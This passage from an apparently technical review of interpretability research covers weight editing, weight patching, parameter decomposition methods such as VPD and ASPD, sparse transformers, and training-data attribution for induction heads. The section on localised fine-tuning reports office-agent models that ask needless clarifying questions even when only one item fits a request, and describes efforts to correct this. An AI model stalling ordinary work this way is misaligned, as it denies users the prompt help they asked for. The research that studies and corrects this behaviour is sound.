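In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to weights in 21 language models. The output of a weight matrix is a sum of its columns, each multiplied by one activation. A small increase in that activation changes the final logits in a way that depends on the column and all later layers. Cui and colleagues estimated this effect by averaging gradients over a set of prompts, which gives each column a positive or negative score for every token in the vocabulary.

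In a test of 720 small changes in nine models, the method correctly predicted whether a token's logit would rise or fall 98.0% of the time. It was worse at identifying the most affected tokens. About 41% of the 32 tokens at each end of its predicted ranking were among the 32 at the same end of the true ranking.

The same calculation gives a direction u, of length 1, along which a column promotes a concept such as astronomy. Cui and colleagues used these directions for three operations on a column w:

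- Removal replaces w with w − α(u · w)u.
- Steering replaces w with w + α‖w‖t, where ‖w‖ is the column's length and t is the direction for a different concept.
- Swapping removes the old concept from some columns and adds the new one to others.

Everything swapped comes from one model, so swapping is not a transplant. Removal with α set to 1 leaves a column that no longer extends along u. But Cui and colleagues chose α from values between 0.25 and 8, and at 8 a column that extended 1 unit along u extends −7 units afterwards, which pushes against the concept instead of removing it.

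The experiments tested ten concepts in each model, changing between 0.05% and 5% of the columns. Removal counted as successful if the old answer disappeared from the model's text, and steering or swapping if the new answer appeared. Only 66 of the 210 combinations of model and concept were included, because the unedited model hadn't given the expected answer in the others. When all types of weight matrix were changed together, the best results were 61 successes out of 66 for removal, 28 for steering and 23 for swapping.

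As a control, Cui and colleagues changed the same number of other columns, of similar length, in random directions and by the same total amount. Across all settings, the chosen changes succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. This is good evidence that the choice of columns and directions matters. The comparison slightly favors the chosen changes, though, because they tuned α for those changes on the same ten concepts and used only one random draw.

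The scoring rule is also lenient. Before one edit, Qwen2.5-3B placed the Grand Mosque of Paris in "the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France". Afterwards it wrote only "the 10th arrondissement", and this counted as removing "France", although the model had probably not lost the fact.

Removal at moderate strength tests whether an answer depends on signals already in the weights. Steering adds a signal that was not there, so its success, like that of the third-layer edit in the "Paris" and "Rome" example, shows that these columns can change the answer. Other columns may have produced the original answer.

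### Fine-tuning only the causal layers

If a researcher has found the layers that control a behaviour, training only those layers seems a sensible way to correct it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe tested this in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) on language models acting as simple office agents. An agent received a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items. It often asked which draft the user meant even when only one draft fitted.

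The researchers first located the decision by intervening on activations. In each of five models, changing the activation along one learned direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. They then trained two versions of each model on the same corrections using LoRA, which trains added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One version had these matrices only in a band of layers around the layer where the intervention worked, and the other had them in all layers.

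To pass, a version had to meet four conditions that Zavattari and colleagues set in advance: halve the number of times an overseer stepped in, halve a combined measure of watching and stepping in, lose at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lose at most 5 points on a general test. The table shows how many of the repeated runs passed.

| Model | Causal layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
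| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localised training reliably beat training all layers only on Qwen, where training all layers made the model drop too many legitimate questions. On gemma, the localised version stopped producing questions. Zavattari and colleagues tried wider bands on that model. With three layers it couldn't learn the corrections, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to produce questions. Once the band covered 18 of the 26 layers, it learned to produce them only when the request was ambiguous.

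They also wrote down two rules for predicting which models would benefit from localised training. One used the overlap between the decision's direction and a direction for the style of the reply, and the other used both that overlap and the depth of the causal site. They did not try a third rule after both failed on new models.

Even the success on Qwen is hard to attribute to location. The localised version trained 3.3 million parameters and the other 15 million, so training fewer parameters may have prevented the broader damage. Training an equally wide band in a different part of the model would help separate the two explanations. The activation experiment also found where changing activations can reverse a decision the model has nearly made. A correction has to teach the model when to ask, and the weights that can learn this may lie in other layers.

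### Weight patching

Transplanting weights between models comes closer to showing which weights training changed to produce a behaviour. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base language models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one component at a time from the instruction-tuned model into the base model and gave the patched model the same prompt.

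They needed a way to measure the result, because following an instruction such as "answer in capital letters" affects a whole text and not just one token. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and took the average difference between its activations at one position. This gives a target direction v. They chose the layer at which adding v to the base model's activations did most to make the model follow the instruction. Let F be the similarity between a model's activation at that layer and v. The score of a component c is the average, over prompts, of

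(F in the base model with c transplanted − F in the base model) / (F in the tuned model − F in the base model).

If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the component has restored 0.1 of the missing 0.5, or 20%.

The components were single neurons and attention heads. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copied all its incoming and outgoing weights. For a head, they copied only the output weights and the query weights, which help determine which positions the head attends to. They left out the key and value weights because several heads may share them. Copying only some of a head's weights could make heads look less important than neurons.

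The experiments covered six kinds of instruction, including avoiding commas, adding a title and writing in capitals. They used three pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama family, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. For comparison, the experiments included a form of activation patching in which the base model receives a component's activation from its tuned counterpart on the same prompt.

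### Early neurons and middle heads

On the capital-letters task, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. The two lists overlapped little. One would expect this pattern if early neurons create a signal for the instruction and middle heads collect it and pass it on. A head's activation would then contain the signal even though its weights alone can't create it.

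Sun and colleagues tested this account by ablating groups of components and by restoring them in the base model. Ablating a few of the heads that activation patching had ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little. Ablating the early neurons that weight patching had selected did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Neurons in later layers were also important in both tests and seem to turn the signal into text. The difference between heads and neurons was broadly the same across the six tasks, although the particular components varied. Early neurons selected for one instruction usually worked best for that instruction.

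Activation patching and weight patching may also be linked. Sun and colleagues started from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and looked for neurons whose changed weights would supply what each head needed. On average, about 35% of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list. However, the two searches are not fully independent, because both favour neurons whose weights changed a lot during instruction tuning.

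A weak restoration can also mean that a parameter's change helps only once another parameter has changed. The product network is an example, with its untrained version (weights 0 and 2.24) as the base model and its trained version (weights 2 and 3) as the tuned model. For the input 1, they output 0 and 6. Transplanting w1 into the base model gives 4.47, which restores about 75% of the difference, while transplanting w2 restores nothing because w1 is still 0. Yet the change in w2 was useful, since putting the old w2 back into the trained network lowers its output by 1.53. Training could likewise have changed the middle heads' weights in a way that matters only when the early neurons supply the right signal. Transplanting the neurons first and then the heads, and measuring how much the heads add, would test this.

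The early neurons also depend on one another. Removing a fairly small set of them made the behaviour collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for it. The later neurons' effects were closer to a simple sum. Ranking neurons by transplanting them one at a time suits the later neurons better and may miss some early neurons that work only as part of a group.

### A faster approximation

Testing every neuron separately takes a long time, so Sun and colleagues used gradients to find promising ones. For each weight in a component, they multiplied the change from tuning by the gradient of F with respect to that weight in the base model. They then divided the sum of these products by the same difference in F as before. This gives scores for all components with one gradient calculation per prompt.

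The table compares this shortcut with the exact method, averaged over the six tasks. Each overlap is the percentage of the exact method's top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons that the shortcut also found.

| Model | Overlap, heads | Overlap, neurons | Exact time, neurons | Shortcut time, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.0 | 80.1 | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 53.3 | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
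| Llama 2 13B | 66.0 | 49.0 | 20.4 days | 28 seconds |

The shortcut treats F as linear in the weights, which is a poor assumption when several weights change together. The neurons in these models multiply two incoming signals and apply an outgoing weight. If all three factors rise from 1 to 1.5, their product rises from 1 to about 3.4, but the gradient predicts only 2.5. On the two larger models the shortcut missed about half of the top neurons, so it is useful for choosing candidates but cannot replace the transplants.

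Sun and colleagues restored only the top 5% of components in each base model. This recovered a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions, and the components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. They also used the component scores to merge models that specialised in instructions, mathematics and code, and their merged models had the highest average score in three of four combinations. These results show that the rankings are useful, but other sets of weights might also be able to produce the behaviour.

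### What a transplant is relative to

Weight patching explains a difference between two models. If a neuron is essential for following instructions but has the same weights in the base and tuned models, transplanting it changes nothing, so its score is zero. The early neurons are therefore candidates for what instruction tuning added, but the tuned model may also rely on many weights from its original training. With a different base model, the scores could change even if the tuned model stayed the same.

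The scores also depend on the target direction v, because they measure how far a transplant moves an activation towards v as a stand-in for following the instruction. A component that helps in some other way, or only in layers after the one where Sun and colleagues measured F, needs a different test. For the later components, they compared the model's next-token probabilities instead. They also studied only the six kinds of instruction for which they could find a strong enough direction, so the findings may not hold for instructions that the models represent less simply.

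The scores depend on the size of the components. Sun and colleagues describe the early neurons as candidate sources at the level of heads and neurons, not as final origins. If a neuron serves two purposes, a single score for its effect on v doesn't show which part of its weights matters. If thousands of neurons share a function, each may score close to zero.

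## Splitting parameters into causal parts

Weight patching and circuit searches usually test neurons, attention heads or layers, the parts that a network's designers specify. A learned computation may not fit inside one of these parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that networks spread representations over several neurons, heads or even layers. Testing individual weights doesn't solve the problem, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out.

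### Two ways to split one matrix

Suppose a layer has a weight matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which doubles both of its inputs. The layer receives (1, 1) when a text is in French and (1, −1) when it is in German. Setting either 2 to zero damages the output for both languages, so the computation for each language uses both weights.

W is also the sum of two other matrices, A with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and B with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the French input, A outputs (2, 2) and B outputs (0, 0), so removing B changes nothing. For the German input, A outputs (0, 0) and B produces the whole output. Each matrix therefore produces the output for one language, although neither corresponds to a weight or a neuron. The two zeros in W are entries where A's 1 and B's −1 cancel.

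A and B are rank-one matrices, so each is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers v. Each matrix takes the dot product of its input with v and multiplies u by the result. For A, u and v are both (1, 1), so the French input gives a dot product of 1 + 1 = 2 and an output of 2 × (1, 1).

Splitting W into its two separate weights is equally valid arithmetically. It would be the better split if the layer received (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for German, since each language would then need only one weight. W alone therefore doesn't determine its parts. Parameter decomposition looks for the split that needs the fewest pieces for each input the network actually receives.

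### The procedure

The recent versions of the method follow the same steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to predict, for each input x, a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1 for every piece. This is the piece's causal importance. A value of 1 means that the piece must stay, and 0 means that it can go.
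3. Multiply each piece by m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink to any fraction of itself.
4. Run the original network with these altered weights and penalise any change in its output. Also penalise high importance values, and any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

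Without the penalty on importance, the second network could give every piece an importance of 1, and the output would never change. For the French input, the best solution gives A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. The output is then (2, 2) whatever fraction of B remains.

Causal importance compares a piece with zero, so, like other removals, it can't distinguish a piece that supplies a fact from one that only copies it. Removing a piece for a single input only subtracts (v · x)u from the layer's output, so it can also be described as an intervention on an activation. The link to the parameters comes from requiring that u and v stay the same for all inputs and that the pieces add up to the weights.

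### From attribution to random ablation

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each piece was a full set of values for all the network's parameters, so a single piece could hold a fact such as "the sky is blue" even if training had scattered it over several layers. APD used gradients to estimate how much each piece mattered for an input, kept the k pieces with the highest estimates, and trained them to reproduce the network's output without the others. It also penalized pieces for using more layers or higher ranks than necessary. In three toy networks, APD recovered the expected mechanisms up to a small error.

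APD was hard to use on larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains that each piece took up as much memory as the whole network, and that the method needed a good guess for k in advance. Gradients are also often poor estimates of an ablation's effect. The paper's method, SPD, uses rank-one pieces, learns the importance values, and chooses the numbers r_c at random. But rank-one pieces split up any computation that spans several matrices, so researchers have to group the pieces afterwards.

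One toy network is trained to compress five inputs into two activations and then reconstruct them. Its first matrix has rank two, but each of its five columns serves a different input. SPD could use up to 20 pieces but used five, one for each column, and their lengths were within about 1% of the true lengths. APD's pieces had been about 10% too short.

The two methods gave different results on another toy network, which used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. Both split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 pieces, whereas SPD found effectively a single block that is used for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen k, and SPD did reproduce the network's computation more cleanly. But they say they were originally unsure which result to expect. If the true parts are debatable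 in a network with 50 neurons, they will be harder to confirm in a language model.

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 pieces were active. In the first feed-forward layer, two pieces responded only to parts of Bryant's name and one responded only to "Woods". Suppressing the directions of either athlete's pieces in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other athlete's sentence.

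Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stored these facts. Removing the parameter directions shows that the model needs them to answer, but they might only help it recognise the athlete, with later weights supplying the sport. After the edit, the model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete. This is weak evidence that the edit removed only the link from athlete to sport and not the reverse, because the question doesn't contain "Woods" and so would barely have activated the suppressed direction.

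They also warn that with so little data, most pieces go unused, and training can write a new computation into them that produces the right answers without resembling the original one. To discourage this, they replaced random subsets of layers during training, so that the new pieces had to work alongside original weights.

### A failure that random ablation misses

Suppose a decomposition splits the matrix W, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), into W itself, a matrix C with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a matrix D with rows (0, 0) and (−4, 0). C and D cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output for the input (1, 0) unchanged at (1, 0). This decomposition would therefore pass a test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces together.

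If a fraction m_C of C and a fraction m_D of D remain, the second output is 4 × (m_C − m_D). Suppose the network's answer changes when this output exceeds 3. If both fractions are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the answer changes about 3% of the time. An adversary trying to change the answer would keep all of C and none of D, which makes the output 4.

If we divide C and D into ten equal pieces each, the adversary can still reach 4 by keeping the ten positive pieces and removing the ten negative ones. With random fractions, the pieces mostly cancel out and the result exceeds 3 less than once in ten billion trials, so random testing would almost certainly miss the failure.

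*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds such an adversary. VPD uses gradients to search for the values of r_c that change the output most, then trains the pieces and importance values to reduce that change. It also keeps the random ablations.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the stricter test with an extreme case. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training text, give it whatever weights produce the right output on that text, and call it unimportant on every other text. One more piece could make up the difference between the sum of these pieces and the real weights. With only the important piece switched on, this decomposition would give the right output on every training text, but it would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. The decomposition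 would fail if some of the other pieces were also switched on.

An adversary can also be too strong. When a network packs many circuits into a few neurons, the circuits it isn't using cause faint interference that normally averages out. An adversary could change the output of a good decomposition by removing only the interference that pushes in one direction. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore restrict the adversary to one set of ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults.

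VPD's other main addition is a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs for which a piece is important. One piece that is important for half the inputs adds more to the penalty than two pieces that are each important for a quarter of them. This favors separating two unrelated computations that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back. VPD could use 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

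The table shows the model's loss on new text with different sets of pieces, where lower is better. The last column shows what percentage of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
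| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Keeping only the important pieces removes about 98% of the pieces in use and lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a fifth. That drop is modest for such a large cut. But a model's loss improves only slightly late in training, so much of what the model learned then is probably missing.

Transcoders are wider networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers with few active units. When all four feed-forward layers were replaced at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. However, the comparison favoured VPD because it was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to preserve each layer's output.

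VPD's clear advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. In one setting, the transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and VPD raised it by 0.42. But the transcoders did well only under the conditions they had been trained for. For example, transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by about 3 when they received activations that other transcoders had already distorted. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across all three settings. This suggests that some transcoders had learned to correct one another's errors instead of copying the layers, which matters more for an explanation than a small difference in loss.

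VPD was much less stable when the ablations were chosen adversarially. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320, when the predictions were useless. These ablations affected only pieces that VPD had marked as at least partly removable. Some of the damage may come from harmless interference, but the researchers think a better decomposition could withstand much more.

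### A pronoun and a bracket

To explain single predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and learned new importance values for one token at a time. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for a small set of pieces that preserves this prediction, first with just the other pieces removed, and then under random and adversarial ablations as well. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

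| Pieces in the set | Other pieces removed | Others reduced at random | Others chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths. One starts at "princess", where first-layer pieces respond to words associated with women, among other things. Attention pieces in the last layer then carry the result forward to "lost". The other path responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one attention piece of the first path from the original model changed its top prediction to "his", so that piece was necessary for the original prediction.

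By most current tests, the six pieces would count as the circuit for this prediction. They are sufficient when run alone, and they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But they don't suppress the pieces that favour other words, so an adversary can change the prediction by turning the right ones back on. The full model's probability of 0.586 depends on these competing pieces and on whatever suppresses them, so a complete explanation of it has to include both.

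The larger set isn't the exact circuit either. An adversary taking only four steps removed some of its probability, and its size depends on how heavily the search penalised extra pieces. For "The prince lost his crown", a lighter penalty gave 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess set at the same positions. A six-piece version of this circuit predicted "his" even for the princess sentence, so male pronouns seem to be the default unless something in the sentence contradicts them.

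The second case was the text "< u , v", after which the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two feed-forward pieces from the full model lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still predicted that something would close but no longer identified which bracket. Pieces in the second and third attention layers carry information about the bracket type from the opening bracket. Removing the relevant output pieces of either layer lowered the probability to about 0.02.

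This case also shows that a weak test can miss a cause. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 158 pieces for the bracket, then removed the second attention layer's output pieces from it. When they switched off all pieces outside the set, the probability of ">" stayed at almost 1, as if that layer were irrelevant. When they used adversarial ablations instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 they got by removing the same output pieces from the full model.

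### Editing emoticons by hand

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, a person should be able to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They found six in one feed-forward matrix and replaced the u of one with a direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

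For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to produce the "o" while leaving other predictions unchanged. With ten training examples, the adapters changed predictions less than the manual edit did on nearby text, but more on the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, they changed predictions less than the manual edit on both. The researchers call the edit preliminary and the example cherry-picked, since the model had unusually few pieces devoted to this task.

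The "o" appeared mainly in emoticons, which is good evidence that v, the half of the piece that the edit left unchanged, detects them. Like other edits, this one doesn't show what the piece originally contributed, because it replaced the other half, u.

### What VPD leaves open

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their circuit diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram. They measure these influences with gradients, which can mislead when part of the network is saturated. Their grouping method considers only pieces that are important at the same position in a text, so it can miss a computation that spans several positions. They have no general measure of how simple a piece is, and they have tried the method only on small models.

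The network that predicts importance values is several times larger than the language model it helps to explain. Researchers can check its predictions by ablating the pieces, so the explanation does not rest only on trusting the larger network. But the adversary's success shows that many predictions are wrong for some combination of ablations.

Repeated runs of VPD find different pieces, which is its most serious problem for identifying the parameters that caused a prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different random seeds and matched each piece in one run with the most similar piece in the other. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, but only 0.28 for whole pieces. Whole pieces scored 0.01 before training, so the runs have something in common.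 Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 or 0.81, depending on the type.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, and suggest there may be many equally faithful ones. They may be right, and if so, "this piece caused the prediction" is a claim relative to one run of the method, much as a circuit is only one of several that pass the same tests. Results common to several runs would be better evidence about the model than any single piece.

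The number of pieces is more stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD from half to four times as many pieces as in their main decomposition, it still used 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the units they were given and divided broad features into narrower ones.

### Tying pieces to activation features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) criticise VPD for learning pieces without connecting them to the information in the network's activations. They also argue that the final output is a weak guide to what one matrix does in a deep network, because the training signal must pass back through every later layer. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns activation features along with the pieces. Each feature is a pattern that is active in only a few contexts, and each piece belongs to one feature and is active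 exactly when that feature is. The method trains the features to reconstruct the activations, and the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output.

This rules out many possible splits. In the French and German example, a piece tied to the French feature has to turn (1, 1) into (2, 2) without the German piece. Splitting W into its two separate weights fails this test, because each language needs both weights.

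Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require the pieces to add up to W or the output to survive arbitrary ablations. A French piece with rows (2, 0) and (2, 0) also turns (1, 1) into (2, 2), and a German piece with rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0) turns (1, −1) into the correct (2, −2). Together they reproduce every output, but their sum has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), which is not W. Subtracting this French piece from W would also change the German output from (2, −2) to (0, −4), whereas subtracting A would leave it intact. ASPD's pieces may therefore describe what a matrix does on typical inputs without being parts of its parameters.

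Cao and colleagues tested edits of this kind on one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They trained a separate set of activation features for the evaluation, picked one or more as targets, and subtracted the pieces estimated to affect them most. They scored each edit by how much the target features changed relative to all other features. They divided this score by the score for subtracting the same number of randomly chosen pieces, so a ratio of 1 means the edit did no better than chance.

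| Method | Ratio, one target | Ratio, several targets | Score, one target | Score, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 6.7 | 11.1 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Transcoder | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| VPD also trained on the matrix's output | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

ASPD's edits were clearly better than random edits, unlike VPD's. ASPD had a higher ratio than the transcoder mostly because its random baseline did worse, as their scores before dividing by the baseline are nearly equal. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, the transcoder had the higher ratio.

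VPD also did badly on a test where a language model had to pick which of five text excerpts didn't belong with a piece. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On Qwen, the language model was right 22% of the time for VPD's pieces and 57% for ASPD's. Cao and colleagues tried ignoring low importance values, which had helped VPD in the original work, but VPD's score stayed near chance on the larger models.

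These results cast serious doubt on whether VPD in its current form works on large models, but they don't settle which method is better at finding causes. The editing test favors pieces that match activation features, which is what ASPD trains for, whereas VPD is designed to ignore activations that make no difference to the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues had argued that reproducing every activation perfectly would mean reproducing irrelevant interference too. A fairer test would subtract pieces chosen by each method and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Cao and colleagues also decomposed a single matrix in each model for this comparison, while the original VPD work decomposed all the layers together.

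Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 pieces. They looked for the known circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary with the right name. They identified a pair of pieces in one attention head, which helps the model avoid repeating "John". When they subtracted the pair from the weights, the head's attention to the repeated name fell sharply. Earlier work had already established what this head does, and the result is direct evidence that those pieces matter for its behaviour.

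### Training models that are easier to split

Another approach is to train a network whose individual weights are already usable units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on a simple task. On average across tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss.

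A circuit could perform its task without the rest of the model, so it was sufficient. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was also necessary. This damage makes it unlikely that the rest of the model contains a complete backup. Such backups had complicated many of the ablations in dense models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. A single weight may still be part of several circuits, so sparsity reduces the problem of shared units but does not remove it.

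Forcing most of a model's weights to zero makes it sparse but reduces its ability to predict text. Comparing sparse and dense models with the same loss hides this reduction. The explanation also describes the sparse model, whereas people mostly use dense ones. The OpenAI researchers try to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between it and an existing dense model. The combined system can switch between sparse and dense layers partway through and still predict text well. A bridge can show that the two models represent similar information at a given layer, but the dense model may compute that information with quite different weights.

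## Experiments that link data, parameters and behaviour

Parameter decomposition starts from a trained model, so it can't show which training examples shaped a component's weights. Retraining tests change the training examples but don't show which weights produced the resulting effect. A few recent experiments change the training data and also examine a particular part of the network.

### From an attention head to its training examples

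In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) started from one attention head and looked for the training examples that helped to build it. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and supply information that induction heads need.

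Their method, MDA, changes the usual influence function in two ways. It replaces the prediction with a measure f of how well the head does its job, and it uses only the head's own parameters, S. The score of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇f(S)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, S),

where both gradients and the Hessian H cover only the parameters in S. A positive score means that giving z more weight should make the head better at its job. The inverse Hessian comes from the EK-FAC approximation.

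For an induction head, f uses random sequences of tokens that repeat. Wherever the current token has appeared before, f measures how much the head adds directly to the logit of the token that followed it last time. This amount depends on all four of the head's weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. When Chen and colleagues tried a simpler f that measured only where the head attends, the examples it selected had weaker effects.

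An example can also help an induction head indirectly, by improving the previous-token head that feeds it. MDA leaves out this indirect effect because the previous-token head's weights are not in S. Chen and colleagues describe the formula as a first-order approximation rather than a complete causal mediation analysis.

The highest-scoring examples were very repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX, computer code and strings of meaningless characters. In the smallest model, the top 100,000 examples for one induction head also scored highly for the other induction heads, but roughly ten times lower for most of the remaining heads. The ranking therefore finds data that favours induction in general, rather than just the head the researchers started from.

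### Deleting and repeating the top examples

Influence estimates can poorly predict the effects of retraining, so Chen and colleagues tested the ranking directly. They trained the four smallest Pythia models with the original settings, data order and random seeds. They scored every example in an early stretch of training during which the heads form. In some runs they deleted the top examples by setting their gradients to zero, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. The table shows the results for induction heads.

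| Model | Training steps analysed | Examples scored | Examples repeated | Share repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 12.2 |

Chen and colleagues give the limit as 10% of all examples, but it applies only to the stretch of training they analysed. The insertion for the largest model slightly exceeds this limit. The deletion used 80,000 examples, which is within it.

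Deleting the top examples delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. To test whether any repetitive text would work as well, Chen and colleagues inserted other examples matched for repeated two-token and three-token sequences, and for properties such as subject area. The examples chosen by MDA still had the largest effect.

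The head score in these experiments measures attention, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the head affects the output. In the 14M model, Chen and colleagues checked for an effect by zeroing the head and measuring how far the logit of the correct copied token fell. The size of this drop followed the same course as the head score, and the runs ranked in the same order on both measures.

The MDA experiments on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters involved only computing scores and inspecting the top examples. Retraining models of that size was too expensive, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million parameters.

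### Timing and outcome

The runs with deleted examples and the runs with repeated examples eventually reached similar head scores, so the chosen examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. Chen and colleagues call the examples necessary because deleting them delayed the heads, but heads that eventually form without the examples don't need them. Even when the researchers masked a random 95% of the examples in the critical stretch, the induction score still rose noticeably. They conclude that the training data collectively produces the heads, and that the top examples mostly affect how quickly the heads form.

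A more thorough change to the data can alter the outcome. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. They estimated how each attention head would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training, and used these estimates to find the tokens most closely tied to induction. They then multiplied those tokens' loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training, with four models trained at each setting.

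With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three and formed them sooner. These results are compatible with those for Pythia because the interventions differed. Chen and colleagues removed about a tenth of the examples from a short stretch of training, and the remaining text contained plenty of repetition. Wang and Murfet removed the training signal for the tokens most closely tied to induction throughout training.

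### Whether the heads carry the effect on in-context learning

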